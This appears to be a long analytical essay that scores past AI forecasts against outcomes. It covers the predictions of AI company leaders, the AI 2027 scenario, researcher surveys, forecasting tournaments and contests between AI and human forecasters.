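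The share kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said he hadn't written any code himself for over two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share was lower elsewhere. Google put the AI share of its new code at 75 per cent in April 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*), and a survey of developers put the share at 47 per cent (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Taken literally, the forecast had still not come true after a year and a half. At Anthropic it was late by months, but anyone who had expected the change to take a decade was much further off.

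In the same talk, Amodei predicted that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer. He was 70 or 80 per cent confident. The four years end in March 2029.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files or booking a trip. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's forecast as missed. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users in 2025, but coding agents spread quickly. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Altman was right that agents might arrive that year, but too early about their effect on most companies.

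Demis Hassabis changed his dates more than the others. In the autumn of 2024 he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) could come in as little as ten years, but by January 2025 he said "probably three to five years", which meant 2028 to 2030. In 2026 he said two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That means 2028 or 2029, so his range has narrowed since January 2025, but its earliest date is still 2028. None of the dates he gave has arrived. By AGI he means human-level ability across a broad range of cognition, which is more than Legg's minimal version requires.

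These leaders' forecasts were usually too early, but not far off on the questions already settled. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes month by month how AI might come to surpass people. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

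They then compared the speed of real events with the speed in the scenario. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, so on that measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace. The table gives some other comparisons, from the group's own reviews and from Todd. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income, expressed per year.

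| Forecast in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had more data and estimated 70 to 90 per cent. These figures depend on the choice of measures and how they were averaged. Still, this was a good result for a scenario that many readers had thought wildly fast.

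During 2025 the forecasters at AI Futures Project moved their dates later, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was late 2029. In April 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group became somewhat more confident because forecasts based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI could complete all gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

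Less than three months later, new evidence surprised them. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the model of the author who forecast the fastest progress had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

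All the authors now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their change of mind rests heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The estimate also doesn't overturn the August result, which averaged many measures, including some on which progress was still slower than the scenario had predicted.

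The forecasters who published one of the best-known early forecasts moved their dates later in 2025, then had to reverse the change within a year. Szilard had similarly given up his patent on the chain reaction just before the discovery of fission showed that one was possible.

### Radiologists and two earlier optimists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, overestimated how fast his field would progress in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

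AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage. This is strong evidence against his advice but doesn't test his technical claim. A program could become better at reading scans while hospitals still needed radiologists to examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton, an expert in the method, was right that neural networks would become good at interpreting images, but he treated that task as the radiologist's whole job.

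Insiders had made bolder mistakes much earlier. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Both were deeply involved in the research, and their programs' early successes seem to have influenced them more than the difficulty of the work.

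### Did they know something others didn't?

The leaders of AI companies see results before the public does. If this explains their successes, they should do best on short-range questions about their own companies. Amodei's forecast about code was of this kind when applied to Anthropic, and it was wrong. Redwood Research, which had sources among Anthropic's staff but no access to its internal figures, estimated in October 2025 that Anthropic would reach 90 per cent nine to 15 months after the original forecast. That estimate was closer than Amodei's, though it may still have been too early.

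Access to private results also can't explain the best long-range forecasts. Legg published his before DeepMind existed. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, a year before OpenAI hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the scenario's date could have taken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

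Inside knowledge probably matters more for forecasts a few months ahead. Anthropic's staff could watch their own research speeding up in the autumn of 2026, while the AI Futures Project had to wait for METR's report. To test this directly, someone could collect sealed forecasts of the same benchmark score from project members and outsiders, then show the outsiders the internal results and ask them to forecast again. If the outsiders' second forecasts were much better than their first, that would show that private results are a real advantage.

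### Did they trust the right curves?

Amodei explains his optimism by pointing to exponential growth. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that something that doubles every six months seems to be only a sixteenth of the way to its goal when it is two years away. This is correct, since two years contain four doublings. Yudkowsky's point about improving tools is similar, and someone who allows for the doubling should avoid the mistake of thinking the goal is far off.

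Amodei had relied on such curves before. He recalls that his group at OpenAI measured how models improved when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000, and forecast that the trend would continue when it cost billions. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. When he predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code, it had been writing more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code for only weeks, so he had no long curve to extend.

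However, people who trust trends can still forecast progress that is too slow. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, now thinks his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been counting percentage points, but on an exponential curve a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is equivalent to one from 10 to 20, not 10 to 12.

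If trends explain the successes, optimists should do best on quantities with a long measured history, and other people who extend the same curves should get similar answers. Optimists should also move their dates back when a curve flattens. AI 2027 moved its dates back in 2025, when scores on the software test rose more slowly than it had predicted.

### Temperament and commercial interest

Company leaders also have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, because such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. Redwood Research thought Amodei had an incentive to make progress seem faster and to imply that his prediction had come true. His claim that it was "absolutely true" is the best evidence of such a bias, because he was describing his own company's present rather than forecasting.

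But commercial interest doesn't explain the others well. Legg had no AI company to promote in 1999 or 2009. Kokotajlo published AI 2027 after leaving OpenAI, and his group now wants companies to pause or slow down. Founders may also have expected fast progress before they had a commercial interest in it, since people who expect a technology soon are more likely to start a company to build it. That makes it hard to learn much from founders' optimism.

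Temperament is harder to rule out. Someone who expects everything to happen quickly will look perceptive or foolish depending on how fast their field moves. Legg hardly changed his predicted date in a quarter of a century, which could mean that he had a steady temperament or that he was following a steady trend.

Forecasts about adoption and jobs help to separate these possibilities, because people and institutions often change more slowly than AI does. Altman expected agents to affect companies sooner than they did, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. AI 2027 predicted that China's government would act sooner than it did, and its largest error, by the forecasters' own account, was about public attention to AI. These are the mistakes one would expect from people who think everything will happen fast. But AI 2027 also predicted that AI companies would earn less than they did, which doesn't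 fit a general habit of predicting too much too soon.

Amodei's forecast about jobs can't be judged yet. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he has also said a company where AI writes 90 per cent of the code will usually need as many software engineers as before, perhaps more. Todd found no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026. If AI reaches the abilities Amodei predicted on time but the job losses haven't followed by 2030, he will have forecast his own technology better than its effect on jobs.

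## Forecasts by whole groups, scored against results

Legg, Amodei and Kokotajlo chose to publish dates, and people who expect something soon have more reason to do so than people who don't. Surveys and forecasting tournaments largely avoid this selection bias, because the organisers put the same question to many people before anyone knows the answer. Since 2021, events have settled enough of these questions to compare AI researchers with superforecasters and the public.

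### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

For earlier decades, the evidence is mostly dates that people predicted in print. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, published since 1950, that Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with human-level mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and sorted the forecasters into experts and non-experts.

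Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had helped. Experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The dates in 15 of the predictions had passed by 2012, and those predictions had looked much like the rest when they were made.

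They also tested the old joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, so the joke has little truth in it. Predictors may instead favor dates about 20 years away because these make their work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current careers.

These results suggest that experts reasoned much as amateurs did, but they don't show whether experts tend to predict AI too early or too late. All 15 failed predictions had put AI too early, because a forecast can't be proved too late until the event happens, and in 2012 it hadn't. A 2012 forecast of "16 to 25 years" meant 2028 to 2037, a range that includes the dates Legg and Hassabis give now.

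Armstrong and Sotala thought people could predict progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, much better than progress that needs a new insight. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. Alpöge proved it 14 years later, in November 2026. But he worked with Claude, and language models have improved largely through grind, in the form of more computing power and more training. If grind in one field can produce insight in another, it's hard to know in advance which kind of progress a forecast is about.

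### Steinhardt's contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the company Hypermind predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected the best score to rise from 44 to 57 per cent, but it reached 68. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a best score of about 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50.

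Steinhardt expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, though he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. This is a clear case of a method expert doing worse than outsiders on a question about his own field, but it is only one person's forecast. Planned Obsolescence looked for similar predictions by other machine-learning researchers and found none.

A year later Steinhardt recorded new forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41 per cent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, so two results near the middle are encouraging but prove little. His improvement fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experts need quick, clear feedback, since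 he had seen a precise forecast fail within a year before he tried again.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

The survey that Grace and colleagues began in 2016 is the longest-running record of what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists later rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with very similar questions.

The 2016 forecasts of particular milestones were reasonably well calibrated overall, but only because their errors partly cancelled out. Game playing and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers had expected, while language, including programming, progressed faster. Similarly, of the two tasks in the predictions Yudkowsky heard at the conference panel, machines mastered the sentence puzzles long before the dishwasher task.

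The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. That summer, researchers expected AI to be years away from writing a high-school history essay, or from beating experts at open-ended factual questions whose answers were easy to find on Google. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

In October 2023, after those models had appeared, 2,778 researchers answered the survey. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model by itself. AI probably reached the second milestone early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning GPT-2, was 1.13 at the end of 2025. A score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

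The researchers' date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability rising over time, and then averages the curves. The date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. This average can hide wide disagreement, since chances of 90, 50 and 10 per cent by 2047 would also average 50.

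A calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because anyone who knows they will choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. It would be good evidence of bias if the survey's forecast date kept moving earlier. But so far there has been one large move, and it followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave forecasters new information. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so part of the change may have come from asking different people.

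Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the forecast date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier between the same two rounds, from 2164 to 2116. They also found that asking about the same milestone in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 13-year shift is within that range, but it probably reflects a real change of opinion because the wording stayed nearly the same between rounds.

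### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar and the institute's staff write that the participants worked through four stages of discussion and that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

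By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table compares the groups on six of them, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. For the AI questions, it shows the probability each group gave to the actual result. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Result |
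|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | Happened |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

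On every AI question, the experts gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Across the four questions, the experts averaged 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Under the scoring rule used for Christiano and Yudkowsky, the penalty for the Olympiad gold forecast was 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 for the superforecasters. The experts therefore did about as well as Christiano had a year earlier, and worse than Yudkowsky. They had forecast a gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, so it came about five years early.

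The experts' four errors, all in the same direction, are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared, and better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and later won the gold medal. Someone who underestimated that one development would have been wrong on all four questions. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they would be if the questions were independent. In that case, well-calibrated experts would see all four results together only about once in 500 cases.

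The discussions didn't always help. On the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, the experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters, then lowered them after debate by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. Both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted that a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. One reader who had looked up the details commented that the experts' figures were too low even before the debate and worse after it. Another suspected that superforecasters defer to each other too much. If these readers are right, the experts had some useful knowledge and let people with better forecasting records talk them out of part of it.

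Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and could easily have been chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

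This result is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it appears. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a formula that ignores the news will do well on those. The overall result doesn't show that the formula would have predicted an Olympiad gold medal, for which there was hardly any trend to extend.

### Knowledge or optimism

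Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more from their fields than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The climate experts expected hydrogen to cost less than half what it did, and they overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60. The superforecasters also overestimated carbon capture, but by a factor of 32.

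The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or experts may simply expect more from the field they have chosen. A group that is only optimistic can look well informed if its field moves fast. Suppose experts give each of ten possible advances a 40 per cent chance, superforecasters give each one 20 per cent, and neither group has any idea which will happen. The experts will get the better score if six of the advances happen, and the superforecasters will if only one does. To show real knowledge, the experts would have to give higher chances to the advances that happen than to those that don't.

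The tournament can't show this for AI, because progress was faster than either group had expected on all four AI benchmark questions. The 2016 survey is more useful here because some of its milestones came late. AI researchers were too optimistic about robotics and games and too cautious about language. Neither a consistent bias toward optimism or caution nor better knowledge of which parts of the field would move fastest explains that pattern.

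General optimism is the simpler explanation of the tournament results, because it covers both fields with one assumption. But AI experts might really have known more than climate experts, because they had more chances to learn from their mistakes. A machine-learning experiment can produce a result within days, while a hydrogen plant takes years to build. The experts in a tournament about existential risk may also have been unusually ready to believe in powerful AI. Six questions are too few to separate these explanations.

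The organisers asked whether Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If he doesn't, the experts will score slightly worse on this question.

### A famous problem by 2054

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes question 21 months after the survey, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

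That is the largest error in any of these surveys, but a median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. If they thought the chance of success was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4 per cent chance by September 2026. The chance they gave may have been even lower, since most people expect AI to improve with time. Either way, they thought what happened was very unlikely. They were experts in the method answering a question about their own technology, so their error can't be excused, as a mathematician's might be, by unfamiliarity with machine learning.

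Within a year, another panel gave a much earlier date. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions about AI every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts. Their median chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Those figures imply a 50 per cent chance by about 2037.

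Part of the 17-year difference comes from the wording, because helping a mathematician is easier than solving the problem alone. AI had also just won its first Olympiad gold medals. The superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts', so specialised knowledge made little difference. The experts disagreed with each other far more than with the other two groups. A quarter of them thought there was at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter put it at 10 per cent or less. Some of those who gave the higher estimates were close to right, but the median doesn't show this.

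### Forecasts for a single year

Some group forecasts of AI haven't been bad. Around the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to predict scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These are the median forecasts and the results.

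| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, which is roughly what an unbiased group would produce. Epoch AI suggests that some people underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would hide high scores that might alarm the public. On SWE-bench, some expected too much because companies were training their models hard for the test.

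The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3's score while people were still sending in answers. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median of the forecasts made before the announcement was below the 24 per cent that o3 had already reached. Those respondents had underestimated a whole year of progress, and were proved wrong within a few weeks. People who answered later gave much higher figures. Seeing one unpublished result a month early, as project members do, would have helped a forecaster more than years of experience in the field.

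Respondents who expected human-level AI late did slightly better on these questions than those who expected it soon, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy was also almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI or other technologies would be. A good record of forecasting scores a year ahead is therefore little help in choosing between people who disagree about the next twenty years.

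The same group did worse on questions about the world outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from out-of-date figures in the survey, which put the companies' revenue at the start of 2025 at $4.7 billion when it was already about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have brought it to only about $19 billion. The group also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

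### Todd's scoring of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted the slowest progress. Experts' forecasts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders' were slightly too early.

Most of his figures come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score passed that a year early and reached 94 per cent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53 per cent in 2025. Most panellists thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people three hours, with an 80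 per cent success rate. It could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the total was already $100 billion in July.

Todd's habit of counting percentage points can produce large errors. Suppose a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 12 per cent two years later, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 64 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to equal multiples, the early movement already indicates fast progress, even though the model still fails almost everything.

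Scores can't rise above 100 per cent, so near the top it makes more sense to measure progress in odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies the odds by 2.25, as does a rise from 80 to 90 per cent. Using odds corrects for the upper limit on scores, but it doesn't make every benchmark predictable. FrontierMath's odds rose about sixteenfold in the few weeks before o3's announcement and only about twofold in the following year. They then rose more than twentyfold in nine months, partly because Epoch AI had repaired faulty problems. Anyone who extrapolated from one of these periods would have been badly wrong about the next.

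Todd chose which questions to discuss, and many were about AI companies' revenue or benchmarks those companies were working hard to improve on. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on employment or economic output, which change more slowly. The 18 months he examined also began soon after progress had sped up, so anyone who relied on an older trend was bound to underestimate it.

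An earlier period might have given a different result. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. At about the same time, Steinhardt's superforecasters were greatly underestimating future progress. The direction of the error seems to depend on whether progress is speeding up, which forecasters usually learn only afterwards.

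### Closeness to the work

LEAP more directly compares people at different distances from AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and policy specialists. Experts and superforecasters seldom disagreed, but when they did, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected much less progress than the median expert, and leaders of the top AI companies expected far more.

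Computer scientists' forecasts didn't differ much from economists', as they should have if knowledge of machine learning mattered most. This suggests that most experts were working from the same published results. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The leaders' forecasts did differ from the other groups', and on Todd's scoring they were closer to what happened. Leaders have access to unpublished results, but they also have an interest in high expectations, and the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

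Some of LEAP's longer forecasts predict events only indirectly. For example, the average expert thought that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a 23 per cent chance that the scenario will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its report after readers pointed this out.

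Experts don't always expect faster progress than superforecasters. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts expected slightly slower progress, with a median date of 2050 compared with 2047 for the superforecasters.

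Superforecasters were also the most optimistic group about AI that makes forecasts, the one subject on which they are the subject-matter experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the institute published LEAP's predictions of when AI would match superforecasters. The superforecasters predicted 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2033.

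Five months later the institute announced that AI had probably reached that level on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) accepts that AI is now close, though a year before he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since been working with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment has the opposite interest, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024.

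A contest with live human opponents had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still finished ahead of every individual program, so AI has roughly matched a professional team but not its best members.

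If that counts as matching them, the superforecasters' forecast was about two years too late and the AI experts' about four. The people who knew the task best came closest, unlike the Go players who doubted that a machine would ever win. The forecasters who came closest had also seen new scores every few months for two years from AI and people competing on the same questions, while most Go professionals and mathematicians had no comparable evidence.
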